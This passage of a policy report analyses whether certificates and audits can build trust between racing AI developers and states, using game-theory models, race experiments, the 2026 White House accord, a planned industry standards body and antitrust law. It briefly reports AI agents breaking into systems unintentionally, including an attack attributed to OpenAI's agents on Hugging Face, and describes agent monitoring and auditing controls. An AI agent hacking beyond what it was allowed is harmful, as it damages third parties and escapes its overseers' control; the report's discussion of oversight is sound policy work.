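4p > 2 + p, which means p > 2/3

Two developers that are each 60% sure the other won't cut corners will therefore both cut corners. Each gets 2, when each could have had 4 if neither had.

### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues use the same kind of calculation to identify five conditions that make cooperation more likely. A certificate most directly affects one of them, trust. Its effect on the other four depends on what customers and governments do with the result.

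| Condition | In the example | What a certificate could do |
|---|---|---|
| High trust: each expects the other to hold | p | Raise it, if careless developers usually fail |
| Shared upside: both gain a lot if both hold | 4 | Raise it, if customers pay more for certified models |
| Low exposure: holding alone costs little | 0 | Raise this payoff, because the careful developer at least wins those customers |
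| Low advantage: cutting corners alone gains little | 3 | Lower it, if failing costs sales or brings a fine |
| Shared downside: both lose if both cut corners | 2 | Lower it, if both then fail and pay for it |

According to the paper, openness about development improves trust, exposure and advantage, and well-designed rewards and punishments could improve all five factors. Even a modest reward can make a big difference. If certified developers earn an extra 1 from customers, the top row of the first table becomes 5 and 1, and holding is the better choice whenever p is above one third.

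### How strict the assessment has to be

Suppose there is no such reward, and the developer thinks its rival is as likely to be careless as careful (p = 0.5). The developer will then cut corners. Now suppose the rival obtains a certificate that 90% of careful developers and 20% of careless ones earn. Out of 100 such rivals, 45 of the 50 careful ones and 10 of the 50 careless ones would earn it. So 45 of the 55 certified rivals are careful, which raises p to 0.82, and the developer now does better by holding.

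If half of the careless developers pass, 45 of the 70 certified rivals are careful. This raises p only to 0.64, just short of two thirds, so the developer cuts corners, as it would have without a certificate. The break-even point is a 45% pass rate for careless developers. Jahn and colleagues found that some food certifiers had reason to become more lenient to keep their clients. A certifier that did so even slightly could exceed the break-even rate without anyone outside noticing.

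Under the stricter scheme, only 5 of the 45 developers that fail are careful, so a failure lowers p to 0.11. This is useful if the rival is careless. But suppose two careful developers trust each other at 70%, enough for both to hold. If one fails by mistake, the other's trust drops to 23% and the cooperation may end. It would make sense to let a developer correct a fault, or ask for a second assessment, before its rivals see the result. Cihon and colleagues add that a burdensome assessment may put off applicants who would have passed, in which case a rival can infer very little from the lack of a certificate.

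A careful rival will hold only if it trusts the developer in return, though the calculation assumes it will hold whatever happens. Both therefore need certificates, and each has to know that the other has seen its certificate. Askell and colleagues think this kind of shared knowledge can be critical for starting cooperation. They also warn that trust can spiral up or down, because a company that sees its rival's trust fall has reason to trust that rival less.

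*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that even people trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. One developer might think a week of testing fulfills its promise to be careful, while its rival sees a week as cheating. Published criteria would settle such disagreements before an assessor had examined either developer.

### When the problem is temptation

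The payoff for being the only one to cut corners might be 5 instead of 3 if the winner can expect to dominate the market. Holding would still be worth 4p, but cutting corners would be worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. Holding would be better only if p were above 2, which is impossible for a probability. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Even a developer certain that its rival will hold would do better by cutting corners, so a perfect certificate would not help.

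A penalty can change this. If cutting corners carries an expected penalty of 1.5, whatever the rival does, it is worth 3.5 against a careful rival and 0.5 against a careless one. Holding then pays if

4p > 3.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which means p > 0.5

At even odds the developer is undecided, so any certificate that raises its trust will settle the decision. That includes the lenient certificate, which got p to only 0.64 and was not enough before.

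The fine must also be larger when the assessment is worse at telling careless developers from careful ones. Suppose every developer that fails is fined. Under the strict scheme, 80% of careless developers and 10% of careful ones fail, so cutting corners raises the chance of a fine by 70 percentage points. The fine must then be about 2.1 for cutting corners to raise the expected fine by 1.5. Under the lenient scheme the gap is only 40 points, so the fine must be 3.75. The fine need not come from a government. Cihon and colleagues advise that failure should harm applicants, including through damage to their reputation and loss of market power.

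Certificates are therefore enough if developers keep racing only because they doubt their rivals would pause, but they need sanctions behind them if developers would race ahead even when their rivals paused. It is hard to tell which is true of real developers. The remarks at Davos suggest doubt, but a developer that planned to race ahead while its rivals paused would have good reason to say the same thing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the contest between competing economies as a prisoner's dilemma, because each cares about its capability relative to the other's and so loses ground if it pauses for safety while the other continues.

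### How quickly a rival finds out

Rivals can also punish each other, because they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose the two developers play the tempting version every quarter, and each stops cooperating for good once it learns that the other has cheated. A developer that cheats gets 5 each quarter instead of 4 until its rival finds out, and 2 each quarter after that. If both value each quarter at 80% of the one before, cheating leaves a developer worse off if its rival finds out after four quarters, but better off if the rival takes five. A certifier that visits often can make this threat work even without the power to fine anyone.

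Askell and colleagues note that repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something more like a stag hunt. But they point out that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a game that companies play only once, since a developer that leaps far enough ahead has little reason to fear what its rivals do later.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study how danger and delay interact. In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a steady, slower pace. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, both firms run the risk of a disaster that ends their profits for good. Let α be how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profit, β how strongly its rival's progress lowers it, and g the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed. The outcome depends on where the risk lies relative to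 two cut-offs:

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. If the risk is below 0.5, the problem is again temptation, because a firm gains by racing even against a rival that would keep pace with safety research forever. Between 0.5 and 1, either outcome is stable. Both firms race if each expects the other to race, and both keep to the safe pace if each expects the other to do so, so a certificate could change which outcome occurs. Above 1, racing at full speed is no longer stable, at least while each firm can see what the other is doing.

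In practice, firms can hide what they have built until they release it. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a cheat can gain before its rival reacts. With the same values (the discount rate from the paper's example and a constant risk of 0.9), the paper's formula implies that the firms can keep to the safe pace only if the delay is no more than about 0.61 units of time. (A unit is how long a racing firm takes to multiply its profit about sevenfold while its rival stands still.) If the risk is 0.6, the longest workable delay is only 0.09 units. So detection has to be fastest when the danger is only just large enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator working inside the company, such as METR, could shorten the delay.

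However, faster detection does not always help. *Racing to Ruin*, the two economists' earlier paper, assumes that stopping is permanent and that each firm thinks its rival might be a "crazy type" that never stops. If trust is low enough, neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. At intermediate trust, both firms may stop at once or never stop. At high trust, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever.

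Surprisingly, firms can cooperate even with fairly little trust in each other. In one of the paper's examples, each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, which is enough for cooperation only because the risk of disaster is very high.

- If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, the firms can agree to stop on the same day. Waiting for proof that the rival has stopped would mean a long period of shared danger.
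- If news takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, waiting for proof is cheap enough to be tempting. Each firm waits for the other, and neither stops.
- If news arrives faster still, one firm can afford to stop first, because a rational rival will soon notice and follow.

These numbers are only illustrative, and real developers can restart their work. But the example suggests that when a certificate is designed for an agreed pause, moderately good monitoring could be worse than poor monitoring. Inspecting all the developers at the same time might prevent this, because none of them could wait for the others' results.

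### When information makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) concludes that rivals should not know more about each other, contrary to what the preceding arguments suggest. It models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum μ, determined by luck, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

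The table shows the chance of disaster that their formulas give when enmity is 1 and μ is 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

With two teams, the race is much safer when neither knows where it stands. Giving up some safety would only slightly improve a team's chance of winning, and in this case the gain is not worth the risk. When both teams know each other's capability, the leader takes only as much care as it can without losing its lead. With a lead of 1 or more it can be completely safe, but with a lead of 0.3 it accepts a 70% chance of disaster to stay ahead.

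The advantage of ignorance nearly disappears with five teams, because the race is already so dangerous that secrecy can do little to reduce the risk. In this model, the race is never more dangerous when teams know nothing about capabilities than when each knows only its own or all know everyone's, but either of those last two cases can be the more dangerous. If two teams have an enmity of 0.5 and μ is also 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% when each knows only its own capability and 67% when both know everything.

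This is a weaker objection to certificates than it first appears, because the harmful information is about teams' capability, while a certificate of good practice covers how careful a team is. The model cannot show what such certificates would do, because it assumes that every team already predicts its rivals' safety levels correctly and chooses its own best response. Under that assumption, teams would learn nothing new about their rivals' safety from a certificate. Armstrong and colleagues themselves note that secrecy can hinder the trust teams would need to agree on something safer.

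In their model, making defeat less painful also reduces the risk of disaster. If enmity falls from 1 to 0.5 in the two-team example, the chance of disaster when everyone knows everything falls from 42% to 23%. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the model to study one way of doing this, in which companies promise in advance to share any enormous profits from AI.

The two views of information differ mainly because they describe different kinds of race. In the 2013 model, teams race only once, so a team can use news about a rival only to adjust how much risk it takes. In the 2026 models, the race continues and firms can respond to each other, so the same news can deter cheating. Frontier developers currently replace their AI systems every few months, which looks more like a continuing race. That could change if one of them expected a sudden breakthrough that nobody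 else could match.

### How people behave when they fall behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people respond to a rival. Pairs of people played a race lasting at least five rounds. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more whatever the other player did. But each Unsafe choice added to that player's risk of a setback at the end, and the setback applied only if the player won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

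The other player's last choice mattered more than the maximum risk or people's attitudes to risk. In the fullest analysis, which covered 338 people, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the other player had just chosen it. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, although the researchers had predicted safer play at the higher risk. They had also predicted that attitudes to risk would help explain people's choices, but the results didn't support this. People who were behind tended to choose Unsafe more than people who were ahead, but this result was weaker and depended on how the researchers set up the analysis.

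The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the findings need repeating. The players also saw exactly what their rivals had done, whereas a certificate is an imperfect indication of what a rival has done. In addition, a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. Still, the results fit the idea that people cut corners partly because others do. They also suggest that a certificate could backfire if it showed a developer how far behind it was.

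Researchers can't simply use AI models in place of human players in such experiments. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested frontier language models on the same game and found that they followed more extreme strategies than people do.

### Showing care without showing a lead

Whether a certificate can reassure a rival without alarming it depends on what the certificate reveals. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom considers openness about safety techniques clearly good, as long as it does not give away too much else, and generally welcomes openness about a developer's goals and how it governs itself. He worries more about sharing code and science, because this helps competitors catch up.

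A close race can leave the leader no time to pause. Suppose a finished system needs six more months of work to make it controllable. A developer with a year's lead can do that work and still be first, but one with a month's lead would have to let a rival overtake it. Having more rivals also makes it more likely that one of them will go ahead without the safeguards. Bostrom thinks openness about capabilities helps society prepare but may also intensify the race.

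A certificate shows rivals only the verdict, but certification can still reveal more than that. If a developer needs a special certificate once its model becomes good at hacking, applying for one reveals that it has such a model. Applying to release a new model reveals that it is nearly ready. Even a sudden increase in the assessor's staff could be a clue.

Certifiers could hide much of a developer's progress from its rivals by assessing every developer on a fixed timetable, whether or not it has anything new, and by publishing all results in the same short format. A certificate might state that a developer had tested every model before using it internally, without stating how many models there were or how well they did. But rivals would then know less about how far to trust the certificate. They would have to rely on the certifier's record, such as how often it caught faults planted to test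 it.

Developers' capabilities are harder to keep private under an agreement to limit them, because confirming that a developer has complied reveals something about its capabilities. The certifier could still confirm that a developer was below the agreed limit without disclosing how far below. If most developers were close to the limit, this would reveal little about who was ahead. Rivals would learn more if a developer stopped receiving the confirmation, but at that point they would need to know.

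The certifier would then know what every developer most wants to know about the others. A leak, or an assessor who left to work for a competitor, could reveal exactly how close the race was. Developers would therefore have to trust the certifier to keep their secrets as well as to judge them fairly, and a developer that doubted its secrets were safe would have good reason to refuse the certifier access.

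## What competing AI companies have agreed to so far

Between July and December 2026, the largest American AI developers discussed a shared standards body, signed an accord at the White House and set dates for hiring outside auditors. These steps were the first real test of the argument that certification can build trust between rivals. They had not yet produced a certificate that one company could show another, but they give some idea of how much checking rivals will accept when no law requires it.

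### A regulator like the brokers'

On 14 July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led standards body for frontier AI, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) ("Google, OpenAI and Anthropic said to be setting up an AI safety standards body"). He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers, and did not want a new federal agency.

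FINRA is a private organisation funded by the brokerage industry, but the law requires almost every brokerage that deals with the public to join. FINRA inspects its members and can fine, suspend or expel them, and an expelled firm can no longer do that business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. Each brokerage therefore knows that its competitors face the same inspections and could lose their business if they fail badly enough. An AI body with the same powers would give rival developers good reason to trust one another.

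Hassabis's proposal bound nobody. Nine days later, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued that such a body would succeed or fail on design choices being made at the time. The most important was whether the government would back it. The White House drafted an executive order for a joint public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* ("Report: Google, OpenAI and Anthropic advance AI safety group"). The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it got further involved.

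### The planned Standards Authority

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began their discussions before Dario Amodei of Anthropic publicly called, in September, for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies meant to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

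Under the September plan, the authority would support outside testing of models before release and write rules for reporting safety incidents. 金融界 reports that the authority would also turn each company's existing safety promises into specific practices. This may be the most useful part, because rivals that have only promised to be careful can disagree about who has kept the promise.

The authority would also set qualifications for auditors, which amounts to accreditation. This is awkward because the three companies would be founding the body that decides who is fit to audit them. One candidate discussed for scientific adviser was Beth Barnes, who runs METR. If she were appointed, METR might need accreditation from a body that its own chief executive advised. 李 cautions that the working group had not yet approached everyone on its list, and that some may no longer be candidates.

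Members had not settled whether the authority should test models itself. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, already does some of this testing, but some members doubted it had the resources for increasingly complex tests.

The companies had also not said what would happen to a company that failed. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody had set out the authority's enforcement powers. The planned authority is modelled on FINRA, but it resembles FINRA more in its range of tasks than in its power, because a developer expelled from a voluntary AI body could go on selling its models, unlike a broker expelled from FINRA.

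In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues for independent standard-setting and auditing over a regulator that the White House controls. The secret reviews under Executive Order 14409 give this argument some force. But the plan as reported offers much more independence from the White House than from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The accord of 29 September

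The White House got its own agreement first, on 29 September, when President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The name is misleading in a discussion of systems beyond human control, because the accord covers the frontier models that companies already train and sell. Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that "super intelligence" is Trump's new term for AI in general, and that an executive order of the same day directed federal agencies to use it.

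Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Each company promised four layers of control, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as hacking, biological risks and chemical threats. It also ensures that they do not break into computer systems "in unintended ways".
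2. **An internal checking team.** Staff confirm that the controls, monitoring and detection are working, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** Someone independent assesses the same controls, monitoring and detection.
4. **A committee of independent directors.** Part of the company's board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

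This is close to the process certification that Cihon and colleagues suggested in 2021. The controls must operate during training as well as deployment, so the accord can cover a model before customers have access to it. The promise to stop unintended hacking came after three of the six signatories, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, disclosed such incidents.

The internal team's direct line to the board also addresses a real problem. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the attack on Hugging Face. An internal team that can report only to the executives who want to launch may well find a fault but fail to get it fixed. Directors who hear from the team directly can overrule those executives, if they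 are independent enough to want to.

### Working "as intended"

The main weakness of the text is that the internal team and the outside auditor both check whether the controls are operating "as intended", but the company itself decides what the controls are intended to do.

Suppose one developer plans for its monitors to review 1% of its agents' sessions, and another plans for 50%. If an auditor finds that each reviews the share it planned to, both pass. The results are useful to a rival as evidence that both companies follow their own instructions, but they don't show which one is careful. ISO/IEC 42001 gives companies the same freedom by letting them choose how much risk to accept. This freedom leads to means-ends decoupling even when the auditor is honest and competent.

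Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also fails to specify who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls. It could also agree on a scope so narrow that it excludes the largest risks, then publish a favourable report. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties before the work starts, published methods, and a second body to review the auditors' work.

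Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and gave Anthropic its ISO certificate, so stricter entry rules for auditors would probably help her business. The criticism is still sound, because readers can check that the text leaves these things out, and the Gujarat trial showed how much they matter.

Some of the missing rules already exist for simpler products. Desai mentions a new scheme from the company AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' association. It combines a common examination of a firm's data controls with technical tests of AI agents, which the assessors repeat every quarter. Quarterly testing would suit frontier developers too, though a model that writes its successor's code is much harder to test than an agent that answers customers' emails.

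The accord sets no consequence for failure. The board committee should see that the company fixes the problem, but the accord sets no deadline and does not require the company to stop training or withhold the model in the meantime. If the auditor and the company disagree about whether there is a problem, nobody outside the company is responsible for settling it.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. He argued against letting inspectors in because the models are very complex and hard to "get into". If that is right, the outside auditors whom the accord requires will have the same problem as officials. Zuckerberg defended the agreement as "a start". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers it in many ways a positive step but says it leaves other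 questions of governance unanswered. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, was more critical: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### The December deadline

The accord gave no dates. In October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to deal with the companies. By mid-month it had begun work and told them to report incidents. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated," according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

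On 3 December, the task force met the six signatories (with SpaceX, xAI's parent company, now in xAI's place), and the White House published dates for carrying out the pledges. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

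These dates are in an odd order. The auditor arrives a month before the standards are due and can spend that month learning how the company works, but may not yet have any standards to audit against. The board committee may then meet on or before the day the standards are due, and could easily hold its first review with no audit to read.

The auditor's job has also become less clear. In the accord, auditors assess whether controls work, but the December statement has companies hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Taken literally, that would mean judging the models themselves, which is far harder. The wording is probably just loose drafting, but a company and its auditor should settle the point before either signs.

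The Reuters report that The Jerusalem Post carried on 4 December names no auditor that any of the six companies had already hired. Anthropic and OpenAI have a head start, because METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports this year and helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents. The accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator", so either company could try to count an extension of that work. Hiring an auditor is weak evidence to rivals that a company is careful, because if all six meet the deadline, the hiring will not distinguish the careful companies from the careless ones on 1 January.

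### What a rival would learn

The table compares the planned authority and the accord with Anthropic's unilateral promise to delay its next training run.

| | What somebody attests | Who attests it | Who is told | Cost of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standards Authority (planned)** | That a model passed outside tests; that an auditor is qualified | Outside auditors, and perhaps the authority itself | Not settled | Not settled |
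| **White House accord** | That a company's controls work as the company intended | An auditor the company hires | The company's own board committee | The board should see that the company fixes the fault |
| **Anthropic's delay** | That a training run has not begun | Anthropic | The public | Damage to its reputation |

The accord's signatories wrote that its four layers would give confidence to each company, its customers and the public, but they did not mention competitors. The only readers they specified for the auditor's findings are directors of the company under audit. This is the accord's most revealing detail on the question of trust between rivals, because OpenAI's board could receive an excellent report on OpenAI, and Google's board one on Google, without either company gaining a new reason to trust the other.

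The companies could change this without a new agreement. They have promised to meet regularly to update their safety standards, and at those meetings they could exchange short statements in which each auditor reports what it examined and whether the company passed. This would reveal very little about anyone's models. The companies would first need to agree on what counts as passing, and the Standards Authority could help with that.

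Courts may also punish failures that the accord doesn't. The plaintiffs in a class action against OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. Duball reports that Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A company that falsely claimed to have been audited could also face a claim for deceiving its customers or shareholders. But lawsuits could make audits worse. A company that pays for an audit has a reason to ask for a narrow report if a frank one could be used as evidence against it.

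### Companies left out

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, and neither did any Chinese developer. The Standards Authority would start with an even smaller group. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, were not expected to be in its first round of assessments, though its standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

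Absences like these limit what trust among the members can achieve. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic might each be certain that the other two are careful and still feel pressure to hurry because of a fourth company that nobody has checked. But adding members helps only if they accept the same checks. Waiting for Meta and Nvidia to agree might have taken a long time, because their chief executives helped to stop the federal version.

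Some people in the industry suspect a less innocent reason for the small membership. They fear that the authority will become a barrier to entry, with incumbents writing rules that suit themselves and that open-model developers had little say in. Even a fair rule can have this effect, because much of the cost of an audit is the same for every developer. A hypothetical $5 million audit would cost 0.05% of revenue for a developer with revenue of $10 billion, but 10% for a start-up with revenue of $50 million.

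Most small companies would be exempt, because the authority intends to assess only models above some level of capability, and few start-ups can afford to train one. Desai similarly suggests that expectations should match the risks involved so that smaller firms can take part. An exemption would address the complaint about cost fairly well, but not the complaint about power, because the incumbents would choose the benchmark used to select models for assessment and could move it whenever a new competitor came close.

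Open models are the hardest case. If the authority required every developer to be able to withdraw a model found to be dangerous, the rule would shut out open models entirely, because no developer can withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. It would also protect three companies that earn their money from closed models. Yet the danger is real whether or not the people who wrote the rule benefit from it. Outsiders could judge such a rule more easily if the authority published its reasons, gave open-model developers seats on the committee that wrote it, and let them appeal to someone who did not work for a competitor.

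The opposite criticism is that the authority would constrain companies too little. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had already founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on safety and common standards. A person involved in the forum's work told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up another organisation. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the dynamics of the race would reduce the harm.

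Both criticisms can be true. Proving compliance with rules may be expensive even if the rules do little for safety, and this would suit incumbents well.

### Antitrust law

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors can still write safety standards together, as engineers have done for more than a century, but good intentions do not excuse an unreasonable restraint. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering endangered the public, but the Court held that the society could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was unsafe.

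An agreement to run the same tests should be fairly safe under this approach, because each company can still release its models when it likes. An agreement to stop training for six months is much riskier, because it limits what the companies can sell and the reason for it is that competition has become dangerous. The law is therefore a bigger problem for the kind of joint pause that Hassabis and Amodei discussed at Davos.

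Standards bodies can also break the law if members use them against a competitor. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a meeting of the association that wrote the American electrical code and narrowly voted down a proposal to allow plastic pipes. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that antitrust law applied to their actions. A vote by three closed-model companies to exclude open models could lead to a similar lawsuit.

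Courts have exempted some stock exchange rules from antitrust law because the SEC supervises them. The planned authority gave up its best chance of a similar exemption when it dropped federal oversight. A 2004 law reduces the antitrust damages that standards bodies can owe if they notify the government of their work. However, it covers only bodies with open and balanced procedures, and it does not protect the companies that take part in those bodies.

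The accord may be less exposed to antitrust suits. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, helps lead the task force, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The commission is unlikely to sue over commitments that its chairman helps oversee. But his approval isn't a legal exemption and would not stop a state or an excluded competitor from suing. Companies that want to pause together would be wise to ask Congress for an explicit exemption.

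### Anthropic slows down alone

A company that pauses by itself has no such legal problem, because it has made no agreement with anyone. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It would use the time to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

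In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how long the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Its median estimate was two to three days, about 5% to 7% of the six weeks that Anthropic gave up.

Part of the reason is presumably that Anthropic continues its smaller experiments and its competitors continue all their work. The estimate concerns only when dangerous capabilities arrive, so it leaves out any benefit from better security or alignment, which was Amodei's stated purpose for the delay. But it does show why developers want others to slow down with them, since a developer that pauses alone bears the whole burden and delays those capabilities by only a few days.

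The delay would also be easy to certify, because a pretraining run uses a vast amount of computing power for weeks. An assessor with access to Anthropic's computing bills and data centre logs could confirm in December that no such run was under way, without learning anything about the design of the next model. Nobody has been asked to do this, so for now OpenAI and Google have to rely on Anthropic's word.

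### Has a rival's audit changed anyone's behaviour?

There is no known case of an AI company becoming more careful because a competitor had earned a certificate or passed an audit.

Several large developers now hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and some may have applied because their competitors had one. But a company can match a rival's certificate to win customers without changing how it trains or releases its models. METR has published reviews of Anthropic's safety arguments since March, but no other developer has said that it changed its plans after reading them.

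Companies respond to what competitors say and do. Amodei called for a slower pace in September. On 23 September, Sam Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, and Anthropic's delay followed two months later. Each step may have made the next one easier. But Anthropic had declined to slow down in August, when OpenAI paused some of its work. In all of these cases, the companies had only each other's announcements to rely on, and no assessor had confirmed them.

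It is too early to call this a failure of the trust argument. The auditors under the accord may not start work until January, and nobody has yet issued a certificate that could reassure anyone. Any effect might also be hard to detect, because a company reassured by a competitor's audit would have little reason to say so. The clearest evidence would be an explicitly conditional promise, such as Anthropic agreeing to extend its delay by another six weeks if an auditor confirmed that OpenAI and Google had not started their next runs either.

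## Certification between rival states

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all subject to American courts, so a company that deceived its rivals about an audit could face a lawsuit. No court has that kind of power over the US or China. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) explains that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, can refer a state to the UN Security Council for breaking its rules. But the US and China can each veto the Council's decisions, so a referral would do little against either of them.

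Governments also have more to hide than companies do, especially in their armed forces. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that AI laws often exempt defence and national security, as the EU's AI Act does for systems sold exclusively for those purposes. Governments frequently regulate these systems through unpublished rules, so outsiders cannot tell whether a rule exists. A rival government may not even know which military models exist.

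States may also suspect a foreign assessor of spying, and the suspicion is sometimes justified. Trager and colleagues note that states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. AI makes the problem worse because an assessor could steal a model by copying its weights, whereas a nuclear inspector cannot carry away a reactor.

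### Certifying governments instead of companies

Trager and colleagues try to get around this by keeping foreigners away from the companies. Their proposal covers only civilian AI, and works like this:

1. States set up an International AI Organization, which writes minimum standards together with national regulators.
2. Each state puts the standards into its own law. In one version, it would license large training runs, the companies that carry them out, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
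3. The organisation examines whether the state has passed these laws and is able to enforce them. If so, it certifies the state. It does not certify companies or models.
4. Certified states ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They can also refuse to sell uncertified states the chips needed to make advanced AI.
5. In a stricter version, a state has to write these trade bans into its own law before it can be certified.

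American officials would therefore examine OpenAI, and the international body would examine their work. A small country without a capable regulator could ask the body to monitor its companies directly, which might also make the country more credible. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, once observed that people might trust a lift less if the sign said the building's owner had inspected it.

The organisation has no power to punish anyone, so the certificate relies on the trade bans for enforcement. The bans also address a common weakness of treaties, that each member would rather leave punishing violators to the others. In the stricter version, the bans are already law, so governments would have to make an effort to avoid enforcing them. Trager and colleagues cite research finding that treaties tied to trade are much more likely to achieve their aims.

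### The aviation model

The closest precedent is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that sets safety standards and audits how well each state oversees its airlines, airports and aircraft. ICAO leaves licensing pilots and grounding planes to national governments, which use its standards as a baseline. If America's FAA finds that a country falls short of those standards, it can bar that country's airlines from operating in the US. Chinese law recognises foreign flight crews' licences only if the rules they were issued under are at least as strict as ICAO's. Rivals thus rely on the same standards without having to inspect one another's aircraft.

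The 737 MAX exposed a weakness in certifying a country's regulator. The FAA is among the world's most respected regulators, yet it approved a plane with a fatal fault. A regulator's certificate provides even less evidence about a particular AI model than a process certificate does, because it is one step further from the model.

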